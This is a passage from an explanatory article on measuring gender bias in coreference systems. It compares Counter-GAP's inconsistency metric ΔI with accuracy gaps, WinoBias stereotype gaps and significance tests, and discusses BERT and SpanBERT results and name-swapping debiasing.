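| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

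The I_across column adds up to 3.5, so I_across is 35%. The I_within column adds up to 2, so I_within is 20%, and ΔI is 15%. The short formula gives the same result, because two clean splits minus half of one double split is 1.5, which is 15% of 10.

Swapping names across genders makes predictions inconsistent on 35% of the pairs, but swapping names within a gender already produces 20% inconsistency, so I_across alone would overstate the effect of gender. The accuracy gap alone would show no effect, because the model gets 13 of the 20 texts right for each gender.

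### Breakdowns by gender

Xie and colleagues also report each measure in two parts. For I_within, these are M, the share of masculine pairs on which the model is right once and wrong once, and F, the same share for feminine pairs. In the invented set, M is 10% and F is 30%, so I_within is their average, 20%. If F is higher than M, the model's success depends more on which name has which role when the pronoun is feminine.

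For I_across, Xie and colleagues divide the quadruples by the gender of the pronoun in the original passage. M2F covers passages that had a masculine pronoun in the book, and F2M covers those that had a feminine one. They interpret a higher F2M as more inconsistency when the gender changes in an originally feminine context.

Comparing M and F is fair because they come from the same stories, but M2F and F2M come from different stories and could differ because one set is harder. The formula also has no direction, although the labels M2F and F2M suggest one, because |f(x) − f(y)| is the same whichever text comes first.

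None of these figures shows which gender the model favours. Xie and colleagues infer this from the sign of the accuracy gap. Counting the clean splits in each direction would show more, because it would also reveal a model that strongly favours men in some passages and women in others.

### Testing whether ΔI is above zero

A small positive ΔI could result from the choice of passages. To check this, Xie and colleagues use a bootstrap test from Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*. A bootstrap test estimates how much a result would vary between test sets by drawing many new sets from the existing one. Applied to ΔI, it works as follows:

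1. Compute ΔI for the actual set.
2. Draw N quadruples at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Compute ΔI for this new set.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Subtract the average of the new values from each of them. They now vary around zero, as they would if the true ΔI were zero.
5. Count how many of the shifted values are at least as large as the actual ΔI. Their share is the p-value.

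Xie and colleagues call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.01. They don't say how many sets they drew or whether they drew whole quadruples. Whole quadruples are the natural choice because the answers to four versions of one story aren't independent.

For the invented set of ten quadruples, the p-value is about 0.20. If ΔI were zero, about one in five sets of this size would still have a ΔI of 15% or more by chance, so ten quadruples are far too few to establish a difference. With 1,000 quadruples in the same proportions, the p-value would be well below 0.01.

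Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use a similar test in *Compared to What?* to compare the flip rate after a targeted edit with the flip rate after a harmless one. They omit the shift and count how often the difference is zero or less. This version gives 0.19 for the invented set.

Both tests are one-sided, so they can only detect a ΔI above zero. A significant result also doesn't show that the metric measures what people care about. Graham and colleagues compared significance tests on automatic translation scores with tests on human ratings. For English-to-Spanish translation, the best combination of score and test agreed with the human ratings on only 34 of 55 pairs of systems.

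### When ΔI is zero or negative

Xie and colleagues interpret a zero or negative ΔI to mean that the inconsistency across genders is mostly noise from the names, so the test detects no bias. They add that this doesn't guarantee that the model is unbiased.

A slightly negative value can occur by chance. If the true value is zero, the measured one will fall below zero about half the time. Lum and colleagues' corrected variance can also be negative, and they follow the custom of replacing negative estimates with zero. This makes a single result easier to read, but it would raise the average over many models, because it raises estimates that are too low without lowering those that are too high.

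A strongly negative value arises instead when the model's answers within a quadruple aren't independent. The calculation with p and q assumed that they are, but the two texts of each gender contain the same names in exchanged roles, so a preference for one name affects both answers. Suppose a model always picks Oswald over Denny and Alice over Dora, whatever the story. It gets exactly one of the two texts of each gender right, so every quadruple is a double split and ΔI is −1/2. This model has a severe problem with names, but we can't tell from its answers how it would treat men and women if it used the story.

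Favourite names can also hide bias. If a model produces 10 clean splits and 20 double splits in 100 quadruples, ΔI is zero. Zero is the right result for a model that guesses, since guessing produces about twice as many double splits as clean ones. But if favourite names cause the double splits, the clean splits may be real effects of gender that the subtraction cancels.

ΔI can miss a large accuracy gap. Suppose a model is right on every masculine text but, in each quadruple, picks the same name in both feminine texts, so it is right on only half of those. Every quadruple is then a (2, 1) case, so I_across and I_within are both 50% and ΔI is zero. The accuracy gap does show this bias, so it's worth reporting alongside ΔI.

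### Inconsistency is not the flip rate

I_across counts changes between right and wrong answers, while the flip rate counts any change of answer. The two are equal when there are only two possible answers and the right one stays the same after the gender swap, because every change is then between right and wrong. With more possible answers, they can differ. If a medical model diagnoses asthma in a man and anxiety in a woman with the same symptoms, and both diagnoses are wrong, the flip rate counts the change but I_across doesn't.

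This can happen in Counter-GAP too, because a model can be wrong in several ways. In one feminine version of the detective passage, SpanBERT-large picked Denise when the correct answer was Roxanne. In the other, it treated both women as one person. The model's answers differ, but f(x) is 0 for both.

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an image classifier's answers on clean and altered images and sorts the outcomes into five types. The same types apply to a model's answers on masculine and feminine texts.

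| Masculine text | Feminine text | Accuracy gap | Inconsistency | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each measure is the average of its column over all pairs. On the same pairs, the accuracy gap therefore cannot exceed the inconsistency, whichever gender the gap favours, and the inconsistency cannot exceed the flip rate.

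Researchers define "flip" differently. Yang and colleagues count every change of answer. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compares language models before and after compression and counts only changes between right and wrong answers, so its "flips" are inconsistencies in the sense used here. The paper reports that including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised its figures on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%. Flip rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

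The choice matters most for weak models, because they give more wrong answers and wrong answers seem to change more easily. When Dutta and colleagues compressed a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters to 4-bit precision, 13.2% of its wrong answers on a general knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones.

The flip rate also works where nobody knows the right answer, for example when a model recommends a salary. It is closer to the principle behind Counter-GAP, that a prediction should depend on the meaning of a text and not on the gender in it. A model violates that principle if it makes one mistake about men and a different mistake about women in the same situation, but neither I_across nor ΔI detects the difference.

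## How can a model be equally accurate for both genders and still be biased?

A model's mistakes about women in some texts can offset its mistakes about men in others, as in the example of the secretary and the doctor. Most measures of gender bias subtract one average score from another, so whether they detect this bias depends on which texts go into each average.

### The accuracy gap and its relatives

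The accuracy gap sorts texts by gender. Let D_m be the masculine texts and D_w the feminine ones, and let f(x) again be 1 if the model is right on text x and 0 if it isn't. Then

accuracy gap = Σ f(x) / |D_m| − Σ f(x) / |D_w|

where the first sum runs over D_m and the second over D_w. A positive value means that the model is more accurate on masculine texts.

WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences, sorts texts by stereotype instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in a paper that, like the Winogender paper, is called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she". Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to divide 40 occupations into male-dominated and female-dominated ones. A sentence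 is pro-stereotypical if its pronoun matches the majority gender of the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. Women were 38% of physicians, so the example is pro-stereotypical with "he" and anti-stereotypical with "she". Bias is measured as a model's score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus its score on anti-stereotypical ones.

The physician sentence is type 1, which requires knowledge of the situation, while grammar is enough for type 2. If a receptionist calls the doctor and tells "her" about a new patient, "her" can't be the receptionist, because the sentence would then need "herself". Zhao and colleagues tested a rule-based, a statistical and a neural system. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the correct links it finds.

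| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The pro and anti scores differ by 21.1 points on average, but comparing accuracy on masculine and feminine pronouns might not have shown any difference. Suppose the neural system scored 76.0 on "he" and 49.4 on "she" for male-dominated occupations, and the reverse for female-dominated ones. Its average on type 1 sentences would be 62.7 for both genders. Sorting the sentences by stereotype reveals the difference because the errors no longer cancel out.

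Sorting sentences by stereotype requires guessing which gender each one will favour. Some guesses are weak, since WinoBias counts salesperson (48% women) as a male occupation and editor (52%) as female. Sorting this way can also hide a bias that doesn't follow the stereotypes. *Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) masked the pronouns in type 2 sentences and had language models choose between "he" and "she". It measured "stereotype", the average difference between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical scores, and "skew", the average difference between the scores for male and female pronouns.

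DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, chose "he" for nearly everyone. Its stereotype score was only 1.3, but its skew was 61.2. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer training on more data, had a stereotype score of 32.8 and a skew of 9.2. DistilBERT would look nearly fair if we measured only stereotype, and RoBERTa would if we measured only skew.

A remedy can also nearly close one gap and leave most of the other. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues trained BERT further on OntoNotes, a standard collection of texts for coreference resolution, with and without gender-swapped copies. The F1 scores in their results table show that the copies reduced the stereotype score from 7.9 to 0.1, but the skew only from 57.2 to 49.8. They report that the copies nearly eliminated the skew, but the skew and stereotype columns in the table are swapped for these models.

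### Gaps in particular kinds of error

Accuracy also combines different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a filter for abusive comments classifies 100 harmless and 100 abusive comments about each gender. It wrongly flags 20 of the harmless comments about women and 10 of those about men, but misses 10 of the abusive comments about women and 20 of those about men. Its accuracy is 85% for both genders, but it wrongly flags harmless comments about women twice as often as those about men.

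Researchers therefore compare false positive rates (the share of harmless comments that the filter flags) and false negative rates (the share of abusive comments that it misses) separately. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) does this with 576 pairs of template sentences. For false positives, the measure is

FPED = |FPR − FPR_m| + |FPR − FPR_w|

where FPR is the overall false positive rate, and FPR_m and FPR_w are the rates for masculine and feminine sentences. FNED is the same sum for false negatives. With equal numbers of harmless sentences for each gender, the overall rate lies halfway between the other two, so FPED is simply the size of the difference between them. In the example, FPED and FNED are both 10 points.

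The false negative equality difference (FNED) and the false positive equality difference (FPED) can disagree. Czarnowska and colleagues found a clear FNED but no FPED for sentences with the word "cis" in a binary sentiment classifier, which means the classifier treated these sentences differently only if they were positive. Opposite effects can still cancel out within one error type. A filter could wrongly flag comments that mention women when the topic is sport and comments that mention men when the topic is childcare, and still have the same false positive rate for both genders.

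The mix of texts can even reverse a result. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they calculated the gap between men and women in precision, the share of the model's predictions of that occupation that are correct. They then correlated these gaps with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 or −0.89 after they balanced the number of men and women in each occupation, depending on the balancing method. The correlation for gaps in true positive rate (the share of an occupation's members whom the model identifies) fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

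Researchers also compare scores other than error rates. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) uses WinoBias to compare how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy for male and female pronouns. For Gemma-2-9B, the match was much worse for male pronouns.

### Original minus swapped accuracy

One measure in this family groups texts by whether they have been edited. In the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023) define the degree of gender bias as a model's accuracy on the original texts minus its accuracy on the modified ones. They write that zero indicates no gender bias.

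A model can be equally accurate on original and gender-swapped texts and still be biased. If 50 originals are about men and 50 are about women, a model that is right on every masculine text and wrong on every feminine one gets 50 originals right, the ones about men. It also gets 50 swapped texts right, the ones that were originally about women. Its accuracy is 50% on both sets, even though whether it is right depends entirely on the gender in the text.

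In general, let r be the share of the originals that are masculine. Let g₁ be the model's accuracy gap on the stories that were originally about men, counting both versions of each story, and g₂ its gap on those originally about women. Then

original − swapped = r·g₁ − (1 − r)·g₂

If the gap is the same size g in both sets of stories, this measure becomes (2r − 1)·g. It equals the accuracy gap if all the originals are masculine, and it is always zero if half of them are. Balancing the originals is usually good practice, but it prevents this measure from detecting a general preference for one gender.

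SpanBERT-base scored 70.21% on both the original and the swapped texts of Counter-GAP, but Xie and colleagues found it 2.30 points more accurate on masculine texts than on feminine ones. They compared the original and swapped scores only to check the difficulty of the swapped texts, which is an appropriate use of that comparison.

Zhao and colleagues did test for bias this way, comparing their systems' scores on OntoNotes and on a gender-reversed copy. A version of the neural system scored 66.4 on the original and 65.9 on the copy, but it scored more than 20 points lower on type 1 WinoBias sentences that went against the stereotype than on those that followed it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems often don't use gender when a text contains enough other clues. That may be true, but the swap could also have raised accuracy on some texts and lowered it on others, so that the changes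 cancelled. More than 80% of the people whom OntoNotes refers to with gendered pronouns are male, so r is about 0.8 and the comparison would show only about 60% of a uniform gap. The OntoNotes score also covers links unrelated to gender, which makes any effect even smaller.

Sun and colleagues describe FPED and FNED as differences between original and swapped inputs too. Computed that way, they would have the same flaw.

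### Two quadruples with opposite errors

Xie and colleagues call the general problem bias cancellation, and they illustrate it with two quadruples.

| | Masculine texts right | Feminine texts right | I_across | I_within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quadruple | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Second quadruple | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Both together | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy is 50% for each gender, so the accuracy gap is zero, but ΔI is 100%.

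Sorting the texts by stereotype, as WinoBias does, wouldn't prevent this in Counter-GAP, because its passages don't have occupations that predict which gender a model will favour.

### Counting the pairs that are right for one gender only

For simple pairs, two counts determine both measures. Take n counterfactual pairs. Let b be the number that the model gets right only in the masculine version, and c the number it gets right only in the feminine version. A pair that is right twice or wrong twice adds the same amount to both accuracies, so it drops out of the difference:

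accuracy gap = (b − c) / n

inconsistency = (b + c) / n

The gap equals the inconsistency, its upper limit, only if every change favours the same gender. If equally many changes favour each gender (b = c), the gap is zero, whether b and c are both 1 or both half of n.

The two counts can be calculated from the two measures, since b/n is half the sum of the inconsistency and the gap, and c/n is half their difference. The formulas also hold for the opposite-gender pairs in Counter-GAP, because each text belongs to exactly two of them. BERT-large had an accuracy gap of 0.50 points and an I_across of 12.57%, so it was right only on the masculine text in about 6.5% of these pairs and only on the feminine text in about 6.0%. Many of these inconsistencies came from the names rather than from gender.

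Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the accuracy score when a language model is compressed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used published answers to compare models with their compressed versions on the same questions. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145, the two versions got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

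A test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 uses both counts. Its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither gender has an advantage, each pair that differs is equally likely to count toward b or c, and in a large set the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose two models each have an accuracy gap of 2 points between genders on 1,000 pairs. For the first, b is 30 and c is 10, so the statistic is 10 and the p-value is about 0.002. For the second, b is 130 and c is 110, so the statistic is 1.7 and the p-value is about 0.20. The same gap is much weaker evidence of an advantage in the second model because its answers change much more often in both directions.

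McNemar's test is still a test of the accuracy gap, because it tests whether b and c are equal rather than whether they are zero. In Singh's extreme case the p-value is 1, even though a third of the answers changed between right and wrong. A researcher who reported only this p-value would have no evidence that the model was biased, although it favoured men in 34 texts and women in 34 others.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so it doesn't suit Counter-GAP, where each quadruple supplies four of them.

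Matched texts make the estimate of the accuracy gap more precise. If the true gap is zero, the variance of the estimate is the inconsistency divided by n, the number of pairs. With n masculine texts and n unrelated feminine texts, the variance would be 2a(1 − a)/n, where a is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy and 10% inconsistency, pairing reduces the variance to a fifth.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this to detect small accuracy losses in models that have been modified to run more efficiently. One version of Llama 3.1 lost 0.79 points of accuracy. The loss looked like noise when they treated the original and modified models' answers as unrelated, but a one-sided form of McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. They object to Dutta and colleagues dismissing losses of up to 2 points as negligible, since such losses are often real.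 A small accuracy gap between genders can also be real.

Showing that there is no gap takes more data. Singh gives a formula for the number of pairs needed to show that a difference in accuracy lies within a chosen margin. With the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero, the number is about 6.2 times the inconsistency, divided by the square of the margin. If a model changes between right and wrong on 28% of pairs, roughly the rate for the 2018 statistical system, a margin of 2 points requires about 4,300 pairs, while Winogender has 240.

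### What ΔI estimates

For a single passage, the expected ΔI is (p − q)², where p and q are the model's chances of answering the masculine and feminine versions correctly. Most models always give the same answer to the same text, so the chance comes from which names are assigned. p and q can therefore be read as the shares of possible name assignments for which the model gets each version right. The formula treats the two assignments in a quadruple as independent draws.

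Xie and colleagues don't derive what ΔI estimates over a whole set of passages, but it follows from their definitions under this assumption. Let dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ be the gender effect in passage i, and let d̄ be its average over all N passages. Then

expected ΔI = (1/N) Σ dᵢ² = d̄² + (1/N) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

The average effect d̄ is the expected accuracy gap, and the last term is the variance of the effect between passages. The expected ΔI is therefore the squared expected accuracy gap plus the variance of the gender effect. The accuracy gap doesn't measure that variance, so it misses gender effects that cancel out across passages.

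| Gender effect | Accuracy gap | Expected ΔI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points in favour of men in every passage | 10 points | 1% |
| 30 points for men in half the passages, 10 points for women in the rest | 10 points | 5% |
| 100 points for men in a tenth of the passages, none in the rest | 10 points | 10% |
| 30 points for men in half the passages, 30 points for women in the rest | 0 | 9% |

The first three models have the same accuracy gap, but the third has ten times the ΔI of the first. An accuracy gap of 10 points with a ΔI of 1% means that the effect is the same everywhere.

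The square root of ΔI is on the same scale as the effects. It matches the size of the effect in each passage, at 10 points for the uniform effect and 30 points for the effect in the last row. When effects vary in size, the root gives more weight to large ones. BERT-large's ΔI of 2.30% has a root of about 15 points, while its accuracy gap is half a point. The root is unreliable when ΔI is close to zero, and a negative ΔI has no real root.

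If ΔI is larger than the accuracy gap, the model must have done better on the feminine texts in some quadruples and on the masculine texts in others. No effect can exceed 100%, so squaring never makes an effect larger. If all the effects favoured the same gender, the average of their squares (ΔI) couldn't exceed the average of the effects (the accuracy gap). A smaller ΔI doesn't rule out effects in both directions. In the second row of the table, ΔI is half the accuracy gap, although half of the passages favour women.

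Squaring also affects which biases a test can detect. Suppose a model is tested on 1,002 quadruples, as in Counter-GAP, and in every passage it has an 80% chance of being right on masculine texts and a 70% chance on feminine ones. The accuracy gap would typically be about seven standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence of bias. ΔI would be only about one standard error above zero, so a test based on it would usually miss the bias. Now suppose the chances are 90% for one gender and 60% for the other, with men favored in half the passages and women in the other half. The accuracy gap would be about zero, and ΔI would be about seven standard errors above zero.

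### When the name assignments aren't independent

The two masculine texts in a quadruple contain the same names in exchanged roles, so the draws aren't really independent. The covariance of two answers measures the dependence. It is positive if they tend to be right or wrong together more often than chance would produce, and negative if one tends to be right when the other is wrong. Let C_m be the covariance for the two masculine texts, C_w for the two feminine texts, and C_mw the average for opposite-gender pairs. For one passage,

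expected ΔI = (p − q)² + C_m + C_w − 2C_mw

A favourite name makes C_m or C_w negative, which can lower ΔI noticeably even in an accurate model. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the texts of each gender, its errors never fall on both texts of the same gender in one quadruple, and its errors on masculine texts are unrelated to its errors on feminine texts. Its expected ΔI is −2% instead of zero, even though it has no gender effect.

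Positive dependence within a gender, for instance from rare women's names, raises ΔI instead. Dependence that affects all four texts equally doesn't distort ΔI, because the three covariances are then equal and cancel in the formula. ΔI is therefore distorted only if the answers depend on each other more, or less, within a gender than across genders.

### Which measure to use

The accuracy gap is the better measure of which gender gets worse results overall. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of a system that screens job applications. If the system overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, the gap in true positive rates measures how much more often. An inconsistency of the same size could mean that the system favors men, favors women, or favors each in different jobs.

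The sign matters in practice. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compares language models with human employers by how often equally qualified candidates get a positive response. Employers favoured women by 4% and the models favoured them by 13%, so the models had the same bias more strongly. For race, employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses, while the models gave them 9% more. Without the sign, the models would seem to discriminate against Black candidates too, only less than employers do. Only two of the 15 measures that Czarnowska and colleagues compared in experiments keep the sign.

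A signed average is also the most sensitive choice if an effect always goes in the same direction. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an experiment set in Japan, language models favoured women for all four jobs tested: nurse, finance manager, doctor and secretary. The average difference between paired candidates was 0.17 to 0.26 standard deviations of those differences. Averaging makes such a small, consistent effect easy to detect, whereas squaring would shrink it almost to nothing. The models may still have favoured men in many individual pairs, since the standard deviation of the differences was several times their average.

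The gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences is more useful when there is good reason to expect bias in a particular direction in each text. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* adds language learners' mistakes to WinoBias sentences. At a 30% error level, recent models lost 3.5 to 5.8 points on pro-stereotypical sentences and 8.7 to 11.3 points on anti-stereotypical ones. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they lost 2.9 to 4.6 points. The mistakes made the text a little harder to understand, and most of the additional loss on WinoBias occurred where a stereotype suggested the wrong answer. Comparing masculine with feminine sentences could have missed this, because anti-stereotypical sentences include both.

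The same gap can show whether a remedy works on the stereotypes it targets. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped occupations, and the gap narrowed for both male and female stereotypes.

ΔI is the better choice if a model may favour men in some texts and women in others, and nobody can say in advance which. This is usually the case with passages from novels, and with any model whose stereotypes might differ from those in labour statistics.

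Orgad and Belinkov point out that a test set usually comes with one measure, although researchers could calculate several from the same answers. WinoBias sentences, for example, come in matched versions, so a researcher who has calculated the pro-anti gap can also count b and c separately for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. For male-dominated occupations, a high b would indicate a stereotype and a high c its opposite. If b were high for both kinds of occupation, the model would favour men generally, as DistilBERT did.

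## What did the measure find in the models it was built for?

Xie and colleagues tested four coreference systems on Counter-GAP. All four use the same program to link names and pronouns and differ only in their language model. The models are the base and large versions of BERT and of SpanBERT, a variant trained to predict whole stretches of missing text. Each system was trained for coreference with 20 passes through OntoNotes. The systems are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

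| Model | Accuracy gap | I_across | I_within | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +3.59 points* | 20.76% | 15.97% | 4.79%* |
| BERT-large | +0.50 points | 12.57% | 10.28% | 2.30%* |
| SpanBERT-base | +2.30 points* | 13.62% | 11.08% | 2.54%* |
| SpanBERT-large | +1.85 points* | 7.53% | 6.04% | 1.50%* |

An asterisk marks a value significantly above zero (p < 0.01). All four models were more inconsistent across genders than within them, and all four gaps favour men. The direction may come from the training text, OntoNotes, which refers to far more men than women.

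BERT-large got 1,455 of the 2,004 masculine texts right and 1,445 of the feminine ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the model's ΔI is significant.

### How large the effects are

Most of the inconsistency is unrelated to gender. For every model, I_within is at least three quarters of I_across, so swapping names of the same gender is enough to produce most of the changes between right and wrong predictions.

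SpanBERT-large's ΔI is equivalent to 15 of the 1,002 quadruples, calculated as the number of clean splits minus half the number of double splits. The same calculation gives 23 for BERT-large, 25.5 for SpanBERT-base and 48 for BERT-base. Xie and colleagues don't report the number of clean splits, but their other figures imply between 15 and 44 for SpanBERT-large. That model was right on all four texts or wrong on all four in at least 866 quadruples.

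ΔI squares the effects, so even a net 15 quadruples can reflect gender effects that aren't negligible. The square root of ΔI suggests a typical gender effect per passage of about 12 points for SpanBERT-large, 15 for BERT-large, 16 for SpanBERT-base and 22 for BERT-base.

"Typical" is misleading here, because the effect can't be spread evenly across passages. If SpanBERT-large were 12 points more accurate on one gender in every passage, its answers would also vary within genders, and I_within would be above 10%, but the measured value is 6%. The same calculation rules out an even spread for the other three models. Although the calculation assumes that answers within a quadruple are independent, which is only roughly true, the effect is most likely large in a few passages and small or absent in the rest.

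### Were the larger models less biased?

Within each family, the larger model has a smaller gap and a smaller ΔI. Xie and colleagues conclude that larger models seem less biased, but warn that these models are still at risk of bias because they are usually trained on more text.

Overall accuracy was also higher in the larger models, rising from 61.33% to 72.36% for BERT and from 70.21% to 76.32% for SpanBERT, and inconsistency fell both within and across genders. The ratio of I_across to I_within fell from 1.30 in BERT-base to 1.22 in BERT-large, but rose from 1.23 in SpanBERT-base to 1.25 in SpanBERT-large. Relative to the effect of names, the effect of gender therefore shrank slightly in BERT but not in SpanBERT. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues found that, for generated text, this kind of ratio tended to be higher in larger models.

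BERT-base also had a disadvantage unrelated to its size. It processed text in segments of at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), while the other models allowed 384 or 512. A long passage may therefore have been split for BERT-base alone, which would make its answers less reliable for both genders.

### Is this evidence of bias cancellation?

Xie and colleagues point out that the accuracy gaps are generally smaller than the corresponding ΔI, and take this as evidence that opposite biases cancel out in the accuracy gap. They add that BERT-large's insignificant gap conflicts with the well-known finding that BERT encodes social bias. The second argument is weak because a model could associate words with gender stereotypes and still resolve pronouns equally well for both genders.

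The first argument is better, since the expected ΔI can't exceed the expected gap if every effect favours men. But how well it works depends on the model:

- For BERT-large, it works fairly well. If all its effects favoured men, its gap should be at least 2.30 points. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.86 points for the gap, so a 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.2, just short of that. This ignores the uncertainty in ΔI itself.
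- For BERT-base, ΔI exceeds the gap by 1.20 points, but both are noisier.
- For SpanBERT-base, the excess is 0.24 points, or two and a half quadruples, which is far too little to support any conclusion.
- For SpanBERT-large, the gap (1.85) is larger than ΔI (1.50). A model with an 81-point advantage for men in about 23 passages and no gender effect in the others would be expected to produce both figures, so there is no need to assume any cancellation.

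The missing asterisk on BERT-large's gap is also weaker evidence against a real difference than it seems. Given BERT-large's standard error, its gap would have to be about 2 points to be significant, so even a gap of 1.85 points, which is significant in SpanBERT-large, would not have been significant in BERT-large.

### Are the swapped texts harder?

Xie and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the original and gender-swapped texts. BERT-base scored 61.58% on the original texts and 61.08% on the swapped ones, BERT-large 72.06% and 72.65%, and SpanBERT-large 76.55% and 76.10%.

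A second check gave a less reassuring result. It used Spearman's ρ, a correlation coefficient that ranges from −1 to 1, to test whether a quadruple's inconsistency across genders is related to the gender of the original passage.

| Model | I_across, originally masculine passages | I_across, originally feminine passages | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.26% | 23.25% | −0.083 |
| BERT-large | 10.88% | 14.27% | −0.065 |
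| SpanBERT-base | 12.18% | 15.07% | −0.060 |
| SpanBERT-large | 6.89% | 8.18% | −0.030 |

Xie and colleagues call the correlations close to zero and conclude that the swapping introduced no systematic bias. But they also present the higher percentages for originally feminine passages as a finding about the models. The correlations and the percentages compare the same two sets of passages, so they can't support both conclusions. For BERT-base, the correlation of −0.083 across 1,002 quadruples has a p-value of about 0.009 on a standard two-sided test, so the difference is small but probably real.

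It could mean that swapping the characters' gender makes a story about women stranger than it makes a story about men, or that the passages about women were harder to begin with. Reporting I_within separately for passages originally about women and those originally about men would help to decide, because predictions on harder passages should also be more inconsistent when only the names change. The paper gives I_within by the gender of the text being tested, but not by the gender of the original passage.

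The breakdown by gender shows little. Xie and colleagues write that all four models were more inconsistent within the feminine texts, but BERT-large's figures are identical, at 10.28% for each gender. SpanBERT-base has the largest difference, with 9.98% for masculine texts and 12.18% for feminine ones.

### The comparison with GAP

SpanBERT-large's accuracy differed between genders by 5.30 points on GAP and 1.85 points on Counter-GAP. Xie and colleagues conclude from this that GAP's unmatched texts exaggerated the bias. They may be right, but the two sets differ in more than matching. The model was more accurate overall on GAP (82.45%) than on Counter-GAP (76.32%). Some of the larger gap could be a real bias that shows up more in GAP's encyclopedia articles.

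The fairer comparison uses the Counter-GAP originals alone, where the gap was −3.19 points, in favour of women. This gap could be chance, because the originals include only 501 passages of each gender and the passages are unmatched, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. Chance would explain the change of sign from GAP more simply than Xie and colleagues' interpretation that different kinds of text reveal different biases. On the full quadruples, the standard error is only about 0.7 points, mostly because the texts are matched.

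### Two ways to reduce the bias

Xie and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training the systems on gender-swapped text. Both of their methods add a copy of OntoNotes that swaps every gendered word for its counterpart but keeps the correct links between names and pronouns. The methods differ in how they treat names.

The anonymised method replaces personal names with placeholders such as "E1" and "E2". The name-swapping method exchanges masculine and feminine names, using fixed pairs of names that are about equally common in the same countries. To choose the pairs, it represents each name by a list v of 55 numbers, each from 0 to 13, for how common the name is in 55 countries. The cost of pairing a masculine name i with a feminine name j is

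cost = ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ × (12/11 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

where the first factor is the distance between the two lists and the cosine measures whether the names are used in the same countries. A standard algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a masculine name has a frequency of 1 in one country and 0 everywhere else. Pairing it with a very common feminine name from that country, with a frequency of 13, gives a value of 12 × 1/11, or about 1.1. Pairing it with an equally rare feminine name from another country gives √2 × 12/11, or about 1.5. The formula selects the pair with the lower value, so it matches the masculine name with the common name from the same country, as Xie and colleagues intended.

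| Model | Gap, untreated | Gap, anonymised | Gap, names swapped | ΔI, untreated | ΔI, anonymised | ΔI, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +3.59* | +1.90 | +0.20 | 4.79%* | 2.30%* | 1.85%* |
| BERT-large | +0.50 | +2.99* | +0.95 | 2.30%* | 1.75%* | 1.30% |
| SpanBERT-base | +2.30* | +5.14* | +0.95 | 2.54%* | 2.54%* | 1.25% |
| SpanBERT-large | +1.85* | +0.35 | +0.65 | 1.50%* | 1.45%* | 0.15% |

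Swapping names worked better than anonymising them. Swapping left no significant accuracy gap in any model and a significant ΔI only in BERT-base. With anonymised names, ΔI stayed significant in all four models.

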